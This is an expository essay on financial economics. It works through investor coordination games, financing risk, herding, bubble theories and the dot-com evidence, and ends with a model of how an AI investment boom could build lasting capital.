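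If all ten invest, each ends up with $2 million, and anyone who pulled out would have only $1 million. If nobody invests, each keeps $1 million, and anyone who went in alone would lose it. Both outcomes are stable because no investor can do better by changing only their own decision. In any other split, at least one investor would do better by switching. For example, if six or eight invest, anyone who stayed out would have done better by joining.

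An investor should join if they think the project has a better than even chance of going ahead. To go ahead, it needs at least six of the other nine to invest. The table shows how the project's odds depend on how likely each of the others is to invest, assuming they decide independently.

| Chance that each of the others invests | Chance that the project goes ahead if you join | Average return on your $1 million |
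|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | $0.51 million |
| 60% | 48% | $0.97 million |
| 70% | 73% | $1.46 million |
| 80% | 91% | $1.83 million |

An investor expects to break even when about 61% confident that each of the others will invest. One who is 60% confident expects a small loss, while one who is 70% confident expects to gain 46%, although both think equally well of the project. The project succeeds if all the investors are confident and fails if they are all doubtful, so either expectation proves correct. This is a simple case of the multiple equilibria that Guala said could represent Soros's feedback loops.

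### Two companies with room for one

Now suppose the ten investors choose between two companies, A and B, which each need seven contributions. A would return $2 million to each contributor, and B would return $2.2 million. At most one of them can reach seven. If everyone backs A, an investor who switches to B alone loses their money, so A can win even if all ten know that B is better. If everyone backs B, no investor gains by switching to A alone either. If the investors split five and five, both companies fail.

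An investor may be sure that the others will all back one company but not know which. If the chance that they choose A is p, backing A returns $2p million on average and backing B returns $2.2(1 − p) million, so A is the better choice when p exceeds 52%. An investor who is 90% sure that the others will choose A would back B only if it returned at least $18 million when the others chose it, nine times the $2 million that A returns when they choose A.

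This partly answers Bronk's complaint that Soros does not explain how so many people come to share a belief. Investors have a strong reason to agree on a leader, but a small difference in quality may not be enough to settle which company that is. They might instead agree on one because of something they can all see, such as a famous backer, early sales or a run of press coverage. But the argument is little help in picking the winner in advance, since it implies that one company will pull ahead but not which one.

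It also relies on the companies needing most of the available money. If B needed only three contributions, three investors who trusted each other could fund it whatever the rest did. They would have good reason to do so if the market had room for two companies. If the market had room for only one, A's larger budget would still reduce B's chances, because A could hire the engineers and sign up the customers that B needed.

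### Financing risk

The ten investors can fail to fund the project only because they decide at the same moment. If they took turns in a known order and saw every earlier decision, the project would always go ahead. Once six had contributed, the next investor would be certain to double their money by contributing. The investor before would foresee this and contribute too, and so on back to the first. Companies raise their rounds one after another, so investors in a sound company might seem to have nothing to fear from each other.

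In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) show why the fear can still be rational. They define financing risk as the risk that later investors will refuse to fund a company even though its prospects with full funding are as good as before.

In the model, a start-up spends x in each round trying to clear a hurdle, such as showing that a drug works. By the end of the round, there is a probability a that it has found a buyer and a probability f that it has failed. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and it needs another x for the next round. Nobody knows in advance which round will be the last.

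Investors also see a public signal of whether funding markets are good or bad, from which they learn nothing about the start-up itself. A good signal stays good in the next period with probability θ, and a bad one stays bad with probability φ. There is always enough money for every worthwhile project. But if investors expect each other to stop funding the start-up when the signal is bad, a buyer will pay less for it at those times, because it cannot survive without a sale and the buyer need not worry that a competitor will buy it later. The sale price is V₁ when the signal is good and V₀ when it is bad.

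If r is the return investors require per period, the start-up's value after subtracting the cost of the round is

P₁ = [a(θV₁ + (1 − θ)V₀) + (1 − a − f)θP₁]/(1 + r) − x

in good times, and

P₀ = [a((1 − φ)V₁ + φV₀) + (1 − a − f)(1 − φ)P₁]/(1 + r) − x

in bad times. The first part of each bracket is what the start-up can expect from a sale. The second is the value of carrying on, which counts only if the next signal is good.

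Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf illustrate the model with a start-up that spends 100 per round and sells for 300 in good times or 100 in bad. In each round it has a 50% chance of a sale and a 20% chance of failure. Either signal has an 80% chance of lasting into the next round, and investors require a return of 10%. Investing is then worth about 23 in good times (P₁) and about −35 in bad times (P₀). Investors therefore fund the start-up in good times and abandon it in bad times, just as they expected each other to do. If they had all expected every round to be funded and every sale to bring 300, the same start-up would be worth 50 whatever the signal.

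Financing risk affects only some companies. If the price in bad times stays at 100, investors never fund a start-up that would sell for less than 250 in good times, and always fund one that would sell for more than about 600. Funding depends on the signal only for start-ups between those prices. Financing risk also affects which projects start in good times. If the chance of a good market turning bad rose from 20% to above 40%, investors would refuse even the first round for the start-up that sells for 300.

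This result depends on the lower sale price. If each round were instead a separate gamble worth its cost, today's investors would gain by funding today's gamble even without later rounds, though the start-up would be worth less. Tomorrow's investors would also gain by funding tomorrow's gamble, so the fear that funding would stop would be mistaken. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that the fear is rational only if it reduces what the company can earn now. It might do this by lowering the sale price, or by making employees look for other jobs or customers delay their purchases.

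Finding a richer investor doesn't help much. An investor with enough money for two rounds will still face the same choice as everyone else in the second round, and will also refuse if the signal is bad, because the money already spent is gone either way. Investors know this, so a richer one values the first round no more highly than a poorer one would. Without a binding promise, an investor can disregard what others will do only with a fortune of at least x/r, where x is the cost of each round and r is the rate of return, because the returns could then pay for every future round. For rounds of $5 million and a return of 10%, the investor would have to set aside $50 million for one start-up.

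It helps if an investor makes a binding promise in good times to pay for the next round whatever the signal, unless the project itself has failed. A buyer who appears in the next period can then no longer take advantage of a funding stop, and the start-up's value rises from 23 to 40. Venture capitalists make similar promises when they agree to pay in instalments as a company reaches milestones. But according to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, these agreements rarely cover more than one future round, and clear milestones are hard to define for a very novel project.

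The investor could instead give the start-up the money for both rounds at the start. This also protects the start-up from a bad market, but the investor gives up the option to stop funding the project. Founders like running their company, so they may spend the second 100 even after the project has failed. The table applies the model's formulas to start-ups with different chances of failure, keeping the chance of a sale at 50%.

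| Chance of failure per round | Value with one round at a time | Value with two rounds at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 32 |
| 20% | 23 | 21 |
| 30% | 21 | 11 |

The larger first round benefits the safest of the three start-ups but halves the value of the riskiest, so the most experimental companies are the hardest to protect. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power plant with a plant for a new biofuel. Investors can fund the coal plant in full at the start because the technology is proven. The biofuel plant needs pilot tests first and has to raise more money after each one.

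The paper also concludes that when financing risk is high, fewer start-ups get money, but those that do may get more relative to their spending. Anecdotes from 2009 suggest that some investors would invest only if a company took enough money to last for an extended period. The paper adds that an investor in experimental companies may be right to follow the crowd, because whether a small investment is worthwhile can depend on how likely others are to invest later.

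In *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, Chen (2025) tested whether doubts about future funding change what start-ups do, using data on 148,880 venture-backed US start-ups between 2000 and 2023. Chen used language models to estimate from news articles how likely each company was to have trouble raising money later, and focused on companies that had raised money in the previous six quarters and so were unlikely to be short of cash. To separate the effect of these doubts from that of a company's own problems, Chen used only the variation linked to wider economic uncertainty, such as swings in oil prices and exchange rates.

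A rise of ten percentage points in the estimated chance of funding trouble reduced patents by 8% and slowed employment growth by 19.9%. It also raised the chance of failing in a given quarter by 0.55 percentage points, nearly three times the usual rate. These are large effects for companies that had recently raised money. However, economic uncertainty can hurt a start-up in other ways, such as by making its customers cautious, and the method would count that harm as an effect of financing risk. Chen also found stronger effects among larger and later-stage start-ups, whereas Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect early-stage ones to be more exposed. These findings may be compatible, because Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's prediction is mainly about which companies get funded, while Chen studied how companies behave once they have money.

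### Investors who watch their peers

The discussion so far has been about investors who care only about how much money they make. Many investors also care about how they compare with other people, which can lead them to follow the crowd regardless of what a company is worth.

Most professional investors manage other people's money, and their careers depend on looking competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this concern can lead managers to copy others and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest in similar projects. Able managers get useful private information and the rest get noise, but neither manager knows which type they are. Employers judge them by their decisions and the projects' results.

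Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would herd in this way only if able managers tended to make the same mistakes, so that being wrong together looked better than being wrong alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, proved that this condition is unnecessary except in a special case. Suppose both projects will succeed or fail together, with a 60% chance of success, and each manager's private information is right 70% of the time. The first manager gets good news and invests. The second gets bad news, which cancels out the first manager's good news, so the chance of success is still 60%. The second manager invests too, because the project will probably succeed and they want to look as if their information was correct.

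If success earns 1 and failure loses 2, the second manager's clients lose 0.2 on average. The manager would have refused to invest their own money on those terms. This effect is larger in the model than in reality, because the model's managers care only about reputation, while real managers often receive a share of the profits.

Investors with their own money may also worry about falling behind. *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) presents a model in which rational investors who dislike risk may still put so much into a risky new technology that they expect to lose money on average, because they compete with each other for things in limited supply. As DeMarzo told Stanford GSB's *Research* (2007), "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich." If most people in a town invest in the technology and it succeeds, they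 will bid up the price of houses, and a neighbour who kept cash may no longer be able to afford one. If it fails, they will all be poorer, but houses will be cheaper too, so the loss will hurt less.

In a companion paper, *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles*, DeMarzo and colleagues use the same idea to explain why investors may stay in a bubble that is likely to burst. *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, a laboratory experiment by Haruvy, offers some support. It found larger bubbles when participants learned the highest payoff in their market than when they learned about people doing worse. But Haruvy's explanation is psychological, that people who see someone else's gains may feel they have lost and so become more willing to gamble. The experiment suggests that comparisons matter, but it doesn't show that competition for houses is the cause.

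Such motives would make the ten investors less cautious. Suppose each is a fund manager for whom staying out of a successful project would be as bad as losing $0.5 million. They would then invest if the project's chance of going ahead exceeded 40%, down from 50%. But concern for reputation can also keep a good company from getting funded, because a manager who fears being the only one to lose money has an extra reason to stay out when others do.

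### Ways out of the bad outcome

Investors and companies can often avoid the bad outcome. The ten investors, for example, could make each pledge void unless at least six others also pledged. Nobody could then lose money by pledging, although they might miss out on what it could have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

Halac, Kremer and Winter (2019), in *Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors*, study what a company has to pay investors who get their money back if its project fails, but miss the return they could have earned elsewhere. In their example, the capital the project needs is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 30. One investor has 10, another has 20, and both could earn a safe 10% elsewhere. If both invest, the project is certain to succeed, so each will accept a 10% return if they expect the other to invest. The company would then pay them 3 in total. But if each expects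 the other to stay out, neither will invest at that return, because the project may need more capital than either has alone.

To rule this out, the company must make one of them willing to invest alone. The smaller investor would want a return of 30%, because their money alone would be enough only a third of the time. The larger investor would want 15%, because theirs would be enough two-thirds of the time. Once one of them is sure to invest, the other will accept 10%. Winning over the smaller investor first costs 5 in total, and winning over the larger one first costs 4. The company therefore pays the larger investor more per dollar, and guaranteed funding costs it a third more than if the investors trusted each other. If the investors had 6 and 24 instead, the guarantee would cost only 3.6. Halac and colleagues show that the same pattern holds for most commonly used probability distributions,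 and note that large investors in private equity funds get better terms.

A large investor can also reassure others by moving first. If one investor holds four of the ten contributions and publicly commits them, the project needs only three of the remaining six. Each of the six should then join if they think each of the others has at least a 31% chance of investing, compared with 61% before. If two companies are competing and the large investor commits to A, B cannot get the seven contributions it needs, even if every other investor prefers B.

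Small differences in what investors know can also leave only one possible outcome. In *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) study traders who attack a fixed exchange rate, which collapses if enough of them join in. If they all knew exactly how strong the currency was, then over a wide range of strengths either a mass attack or no attack could be a stable outcome. But if each trader has a slightly different estimate, only one outcome remains for each level of strength. With many small traders, some attacks that would have profited all of them never happen, because each trader doubts that enough others will join. A single trader who controlled all the money would not have this problem.

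The same reasoning applies to the ten investors if their estimates of what the project will pay differ slightly. An investor who is exactly undecided doesn't know how their estimate ranks among the ten, so the number of others who are more optimistic is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine. The project needs at least six of those others, so it has a 40% chance of succeeding. The investor will therefore join only if the project pays more than 2.5 times their money, and the project that would have doubled it goes unfunded. The argument holds only if some conceivable projects are so good that an investor would back them alone, and others are so poor that nobody would back them.

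If investors are choosing between two companies that both pay more than 2.5 times their money, this reasoning favours the better one, even if it is only slightly better. Small differences in quality can therefore decide the winner, provided investors rely mainly on their own estimates and cannot see a leader. In the currency model, Corsetti and colleagues found that a large trader influenced small traders much more when they could see its position before deciding. An early, well-publicised investment by a large backer could similarly outweigh a small difference in quality between two companies.

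## Why bubbles last and how they end

If some investors can tell that a share is overpriced, a bubble in it should not last long. Owners who know that a share trading at 150 is worth only 100 should sell it, and other investors who know this should sell it short, until the price falls to 100. The economist Eugene Fama made this argument in 1965. Abreu and Brunnermeier explain in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) that many people who hold this view accept that some traders are irrational but think well-informed traders will correct their mistakes.

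A bubble is even harder to explain if everyone knows when it will end. Suppose all traders know that an overpriced share will fall to 100 on 31 December. Nobody will pay more than 100 on 30 December, so nobody will pay more on 29 December either, and so on back to today. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2025) presents a model in which a bubble can exist only because investors don't know when it will collapse.

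### How fast a bubble has to grow

When the end date is uncertain, an investor can knowingly hold an overpriced share and still expect a normal return. *From Rational Bubbles to Crashes* describes a model of this kind by the economist Olivier Blanchard. The share price is the fundamental value plus a bubble, B. In each period the bubble either bursts, with probability c, and drops to zero, or survives and grows to B′. If investors require a return of r, they will hold the bubble only if

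(1 − c)B′ = (1 + r)B, which gives B′ = B(1 + r)/(1 − c).

Suppose investors require 5% a year and the bubble has a 30% chance of bursting each year. To give them that return on average, the bubble must grow by a factor of 1.05/0.7, or 50% a year, while it survives. If the company's fundamentals justify a price of 100 and the share trades at 120, the bubble of 20 has to reach 30 after one year, 45 after two and about 152 after five. It has about a 17% chance of lasting five years.

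The more likely a bubble is to burst, the faster it has to grow. With a 50% chance of bursting each year, it would have to grow by 110% a year, which would turn 20 into more than 33,000 within a decade. *Bubble Economics* (2023) explains that bubbles with a high probability of collapse cannot exist in such models because they would outgrow buyers' money.

The formula shows that holding an overpriced share isn't necessarily foolish. But it doesn't explain how the bubble started, and it assumes that all investors hold the same beliefs and that there will always be new buyers. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) also note in *Bubbles for Fama* that recent evidence has gone against theories of this type. Most other explanations assume that investors differ in what they believe or know.

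### Why informed investors don't sell

An owner may keep an overpriced share, hoping to sell it to someone more optimistic. *Overconfidence and speculative bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) shows that this hope can raise the price even if nobody is especially optimistic today. In its model, groups of investors disagree because each is too confident in its own information, and pessimists cannot sell short.

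Suppose two groups both value a share at 100. In six months, each group will have interpreted the news in its own way and will value the share at either 120 or 80, with even odds and independently of the other group. Whoever owns the share can then keep it or sell it to the other group. It will therefore be worth 120 to its owner unless both groups value it at 80, which has a one-in-four chance. Both groups will pay 110 for the share now, although neither thinks the company is worth more than 100 a share. If the later valuations were either 60 or 140 instead, they would pay 120.

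In this theory, even small disagreements can produce a bubble, which comes with heavy trading and volatile prices. A tax on trading would greatly reduce speculation if trading was otherwise cheap, but would do little to shrink the bubble. The theory seems particularly relevant to young companies, because people disagree most about businesses with no track record and usually have no practical way to sell short the shares of an unlisted company.

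Informed investors may buy an overpriced share because they expect others to follow the trend. In *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1989), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues modelled markets in which some traders buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. In *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* (2012), Arnold and Brunner set out a version of the model that is easy to work through with numbers.

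Suppose a share is worth 100 until good news raises its expected payout to 110. Informed traders get the news on day 1 and ordinary investors get it on day 2. On day 2, trend-followers buy one share for every 2 that the price rose on day 1. The share pays out on day 3, and the exact amount is uncertain until then.

Without informed traders, the price stays at 100 on day 1 and moves to 110 on day 2. The trend-followers see no rise on day 1, so they do nothing. With informed traders, the price jumps to 120 on day 1 and stays there on day 2. The rise of 20 leads trend-followers to buy 10 shares. The other investors have to sell them those shares short, and because the payout is uncertain, they require a price above 110. If the price they require rises by 1 with each share they sell, they will sell 10 shares only at 120. Informed traders can foresee this, so they bid the price up to 120 on day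 1.

Informed traders make the overpricing worse only if trend-followers are still reacting to the original rise on the last day of trading. Arnold and Brunner add another day of trading before the payout and assume that trend-followers respond only to the latest price change. In their version, informed traders take the price to 110 and keep it there. Without them, it would reach 110 a day later and go on to 115.

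Betting against an overpriced share is also risky. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that a trader can lose money even on a bet certain to pay off eventually. In its example, identical contracts for German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will profit when the two prices meet, and needs to deposit only 6,500 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the Frankfurt exchange will demand another 5,000 marks. A trader who doesn't have the money must close the position at a loss.

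Professional traders mostly use other people's money, which makes this problem worse. Suppose a fund with $100 million from clients sells short $50 million of shares that are worth half their price. The shares first rise by 40%, and the fund loses $20 million. If clients withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost, the fund is left with $60 million. The bet is now more attractive, since the shares have further to fall, but the fund has less money to make it with. If the fund has to buy back some of the shares, it pushes the price even higher.

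Shleifer and Vishny's model is about underpriced assets, but the same logic applies to overpriced ones. They argue that the clients may be acting reasonably, because they can't judge the fund's strategy directly. They have to judge the manager by results, and they can't easily tell bad luck from incompetence. Managers know this and bet less from the start. Informed traders may therefore do least to correct prices when they are furthest from fundamentals.

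### Waiting for others to sell

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, funds cannot correct the price because they don't have enough money. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, informed traders together have enough money to end the bubble at any time, but they let it grow.

The price rises quickly, and at first the fundamentals justify it. At some unknown moment the price overtakes the fundamentals, and informed traders then notice this one after another. None of them knows whether they noticed earlier or later than the others. The bubble bursts once a certain fraction of them have sold. If too few sell, it still bursts when it reaches a maximum size.

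Each trader weighs the extra growth from staying invested against the risk of a crash. Suppose the price is rising by 3% a month, other investments earn 0.5%, and a crash would take 25% off the price. Staying for another month gains an extra 2.5% if the bubble survives and loses about 25% if it doesn't, so staying has the better expected return as long as the chance of a crash that month is below roughly one in ten. Traders who leave just before the crash do best, and those who leave very early miss most of the gains.

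Suppose ten funds notice the overpricing, one a month starting in January, and the bubble bursts when six have sold. The fund that notices in June is the sixth, but it doesn't know whether it is the first, the tenth or somewhere in between. If every fund waits a year after noticing, the sixth sells in June of the following year and the bubble bursts. By then all ten have known about the overpricing for at least eight months.

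The bubble's maximum size limits how long it can last, but traders can't reason backwards from that limit, as they did from 31 December, because nobody knows when the bubble began. If traders notice the bubble at sufficiently different times, they never burst it themselves, and it grows to its maximum size. If they notice it closer together, their selling ends it sooner, but it still lasts for a substantial time.

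The model also explains how minor news can cause a crash. An announcement that everyone sees at the same time can lead traders to sell together, even if it contains little information about the company. A fall in the price can do the same.

### What hedge funds did in the dot-com boom

In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) studied what sophisticated investors did during the dot-com boom, when the prices of internet and other technology shares soared until March 2000. They collected the quarterly reports on US shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers had to file, as large investors, from 1998 to 2000. They treated the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest share prices relative to sales as the most likely to be overpriced. Shares in these companies quadrupled in price in about two years, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of 2000.

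In March 2000 hedge funds had 31% of their share portfolios in this group of technology shares, which made up only 21% of the market. The funds' reports of their holdings leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel estimated these from the funds' monthly returns and found that short selling did not cancel out the technology holdings. Even funds that specialised in short selling did not single out technology shares until after July 1999.

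The funds seem to have timed their technology investments skillfully. On average, they held 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked, but only 0.40% by the end of the quarter in which it peaked. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. Copying their other holdings would have brought almost no advantage. The study covers only twelve quarters, so luck could explain some of this.

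These findings fit the theories of De Long and of Abreu and Brunnermeier better than an explanation based only on the danger of short selling. That danger can explain why funds didn't bet against technology shares, but not why they bought so many. But the funds owned only about 0.3% of all US shares, so the study can't show that they drove prices up. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) covers a wider range of investors and reports that institutions bought more of the newly issued technology shares than individuals did. In March 2000, many kinds of institutions sold, while individuals bought faster than before. This is roughly what Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts.

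Fund managers who stay out of a bubble can lose clients before prices fall. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management refused to join the technology boom and sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999. In the last quarter of that year, clients withdrew about 25% of the money in its Jaguar Fund, even though Tiger had doubled the notice period for withdrawals to six months. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing the main fund, just as technology shares began to fall.

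Soros's firm instead raised the technology part of its share portfolio from under 20% to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999, and its Quantum Fund attracted new money. The fund lost heavily when prices fell. Its manager, Stanley Druckenmiller, had known that the shares were overvalued, but said of the timing, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000, but the firm survived.

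### How a boom reverses

Once prices fall, a company that depends on new money loses the advantages of its high valuation. It has to sell a much larger stake to raise the same sum, and investors may refuse to invest at any price if they doubt that anyone will fund the next round.

The company then has to cut spending, and loses the earnings investors expected from the projects it cancels. Staff who accepted shares instead of cash have in effect taken a pay cut, and the best of them can easily find other jobs. Customers may doubt that the company will last and look for another supplier.

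Unlike shares, debt has to be repaid by a set date. Suppose a company borrows for three years to build a factory that will take ten years to pay for itself. The company will have to replace the loan when it falls due. If lenders have become nervous by then, the company can fail even though the factory would eventually have earned enough to repay them.

Debt also forces investors to sell when prices fall. Suppose an investor owns shares worth 100 and has borrowed 50 against them, the most the lender allows at a limit of half the shares' value. If the shares fall by 10%, the investor owns 90 and owes 50, and must sell shares worth 10 and repay that much of the loan to get back within the limit. If the limit had been 80% and the investor had borrowed 80, the same fall would have forced the investor to sell shares worth 40.

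When borrowers are forced to sell shares they pledged as collateral, the price falls further. This reduces the value of the shares that other borrowers have pledged, so they have to sell too. The best-informed investors may be unable to buy because they are in debt or their clients are withdrawing money. The prices of houses and factories fall in the same way when lenders seize them and sell them all at once.

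### Booms funded by shares and by debt

Suppose a company worth $10 billion at the peak of a boom turns out to be worth $2 billion. If it raised all its money by selling shares, its shareholders lose $8 billion, but it has no loans to repay and can keep operating until its cash runs out. If it owes $5 billion, its shareholders lose their entire $5 billion and its lenders lose $3 billion. The total loss is the same, but in the second case the company is bankrupt.

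Lenders' losses may also hurt companies that had nothing to do with the boom, because a bank that has lost money on one industry has less to lend to others. Brunnermeier makes this point about credit-funded bubbles in lecture slides, and notes that loans to risky "subprime" borrowers were only 4% of the US mortgage market. Losses on these loans still helped set off the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

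Companies funded by shares are also better placed to prove their investors right. If customers arrive three years later than expected, a company with cash and no debt may still be there to serve them, while one with loans due after two years may have lost its factory to its creditors. But even when a company has no debt, its shareholders may have borrowed heavily to buy its shares, and they will have to sell if the price falls.

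### Can anyone recognise a bubble in advance?

Bubbles are easier to identify after they burst than before. Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and argues that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline. Statistical tests often give late warnings. According to *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026), a standard test for explosive price growth detects only the last phase of the dot-com boom in the Nasdaq index, and none of the 2020 to 2025 rise that accompanied the AI boom.

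Greenwood and colleagues tested Fama's claim on US share prices from 1926 to 2014, divided into 48 industries. They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from earlier falls, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 such run-ups. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the following two years, and 21 of the 40 run-ups were followed by one. They repeated the test with higher and lower thresholds, and with industries in other countries from the 1980s onwards.

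| Minimum rise over two years | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups elsewhere | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

For comparison, the chance of a crash in any two-year period was 14% for US industries and 24% elsewhere. A crash was therefore more likely after a steep rise. But Fama was right about average returns. In the two years after a rise of 100%, US industries performed about the same as the market, because the 21 that crashed lost 42% on average and the other 19 gained 46%. Shares in US software companies rose steeply in 1978, 1992 and 1999, but crashed within two years only after the 1999 rise.

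Even a correct warning would have been hard to profit from. In the 21 run-ups that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked, about six months after the run-up first met the definition. Computer hardware shares met it in March 1999 and then gained another 113% over 17 months. Anyone who sold them short that March and held on would have lost more than the original value of the position before the crash.

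Understanding the theory doesn't solve the timing problem either. Park (2026), in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, gave three AI language models disguised monthly data on US share prices from the dot-com boom and the years around the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and had them forecast the next month's movement. An explanation of Soros's theory helped Gemini 3 Pro, and helped GPT-5 when it was given five years of past prices, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 forecast a fall too early in the dot-com boom. In that episode, none of the models matched the risk-adjusted return from holding shares throughout. The models had only 144 months to forecast, so many of the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

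Greenwood and colleagues found other warning signs that investors could have seen at the time. Run-ups were more likely to end in a crash if prices had become more volatile, the rise had accelerated, newer companies had risen more than older ones, or many companies had issued new shares. Several of these signs also predicted low average returns, which counts against Fama's argument by his own standard. Sales growth did not help identify which US run-ups would crash. Issuing shares is also the main way a company turns a high valuation into cheap funding, so an industry making good use of its investors' enthusiasm can look much like one about to crash.

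Many of the 40 run-ups belonged to the same few booms, such as those of the late 1920s and late 1990s, so the sample is effectively smaller than 40. After the researchers adjusted for this overlap and for the number of warning signs they had tried, at least five signs still predicted returns. Similar results from other countries add some support, though many of those run-ups happened at the same time as each other.

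The best reply to Fama is therefore that investors can sometimes recognise a high risk of a crash, even if they can't predict its date. A crash alone doesn't prove that the earlier price was unreasonable, since investors may have had good reason for hope and then received bad news. Share prices alone also can't show whether the 19 US run-ups without a crash lasted because investors had forecast correctly or because high prices had made the companies stronger.

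## When an overvaluation pays for lasting capacity

If a telecoms company sells overvalued shares and spends the money on cable, the cable is still in the ground after the share price collapses. An economy can therefore gain lasting capacity from a boom in which many investors lose money, but only if high prices make companies build more than they otherwise would and what they build stays useful.

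### Prices that rise and fall without a mistake

Share prices can also fall after a boom even if nobody was foolish. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models a new technology that nobody can evaluate at first. A few small companies try it, and everyone learns from their results. After some years, the rest of the economy decides whether to adopt it, and adoption is expensive and irreversible.

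Uncertainty about their growth makes the small companies more valuable. Suppose a company has even odds of growing by 20% a year for ten years or not growing at all. It will end up at either 6.2 times its present size or the same size, for an average of 3.6 times. A company certain to grow by 10% a year will reach only 2.6 times its present size over the same period.

Good results raise expected profits, which pushes share prices up. But they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. While only a few small companies use it, a disappointment would barely affect anyone's total wealth. Once everyone's income depends on it, investors can't escape the risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return, which pushes prices down. A share that pays 10 a year forever is worth 200 to investors who require a 5% return. If good news raises the payment to 12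 but investors now require 8%, the share is worth 150.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of such an economy, and the technology was adopted in about 2% of them. In those cases, the small companies' shares typically rose and then fell, and on the average path the fall lasted five years. Investors didn't expect the fall, because they didn't know the technology would be adopted. The pattern looks predictable only to people who study the technologies that succeeded.

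Some evidence from the internet boom and from American railways before the Civil War fits the theory. Nasdaq shares' tendency to move with the wider market doubled between 1997 and 2002. Railway shares' tendency to do so also rose sharply in the 1850s, and they fell further than other shares up to 1857. But if nobody could have predicted the falls, it is hard to explain why Greenwood and colleagues found warning signs of low returns, or why Druckenmiller already thought technology shares were overvalued. Rising risk may therefore explain part of the fall in technology shares, but probably not all.

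In this model, share prices don't affect what gets built. The economy adopts the technology because of what people have learned about its productivity.

### Two possible economies

The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, studies a case in which prices do matter. In the July 2026 version of the paper, the economy's capital, such as buildings, machines and data centres, changes according to

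growth rate of K = ψ log q − δ.

K is the amount of capital, and q is its market price divided by its replacement cost. The number ψ measures how strongly investment responds to q, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. In the paper's numerical illustration, ψ is 0.4 and δ is 5%, so capital stays constant when q is about 1.13, which is called q̄, and grows by 5.5% a year when q is 1.3. Capital has to stop growing eventually, so q can't stay above q̄ forever.

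Normally, each extra unit of capital earns less than the one before. A warehouse with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh forklift. But if it can also buy AI drivers, the twentieth forklift may be as useful as the tenth. In the model, AI has this effect over a certain range of capital, where the yearly payout per unit, d(K), stays flat. Below that range companies don't use AI, and above it they run into limits such as a shortage of data or power, so in both cases d(K) falls as capital grows.

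AI also shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. The model assumes that owners value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer, so they accept a lower return. The long-run interest rate is

R = ρ/(1 + θq̄K),

where ρ is the owners' impatience to spend, θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth, and q̄K is their wealth. Capital can stay at the same level only if it pays enough to cover wear and this return:

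d(K) = q̄(δ + R).

The table applies these formulas to the paper's illustrative values, with ρ at 7% and θ at 1. Payouts are annual, in cents per dollar of the capital's replacement cost.

| Capital, K | Payout | Payout that owners require | Long-run interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 (low state) | 9.11 | 9.11 | 3.0% |
| 1.19 (AI use begins) | 8.90 | 9.04 | 3.0% |
| 1.28 (threshold) | 8.90 | 8.90 | 2.9% |
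| 1.44 (AI reaches its limit) | 8.90 | 8.68 | 2.7% |
| 1.53 (high state) | 8.56 | 8.56 | 2.6% |

When the capital stock is between 1.15 and 1.28, capital earns less than its owners require. If investors judge returns correctly, they value capital so low that companies don't replace everything that wears out, and the capital stock shrinks back to 1.15. Between 1.28 and 1.53, capital earns more than its owners require, so the capital stock grows. An economy that starts at 1.15 with correct prices therefore stays there, even though it could sustain a third more capital.

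### The race between building and learning

A temporary mistake can take the economy past the threshold. Suppose investors overestimate the return on capital:

perceived return = actual return + x.

Investors expect an excess return x that does not exist. This belief raises the price of capital, which speeds up investment. The interest rate also rises during the boom because companies want so much money for building. If capital passes 1.28, the price can fall back to a correct level and capital will still keep growing.

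The smallest x that keeps the path to the high state open is

x* = θ(d − q̄δ)(K* − K),

where K* is the threshold of 1.28 and d is the flat payout of 8.90 cents. The formula applies once companies have started to use AI. Before that, x* stays at its value for K = 1.19, which is 0.29 percentage points a year. It then falls steadily to zero as capital approaches the threshold.

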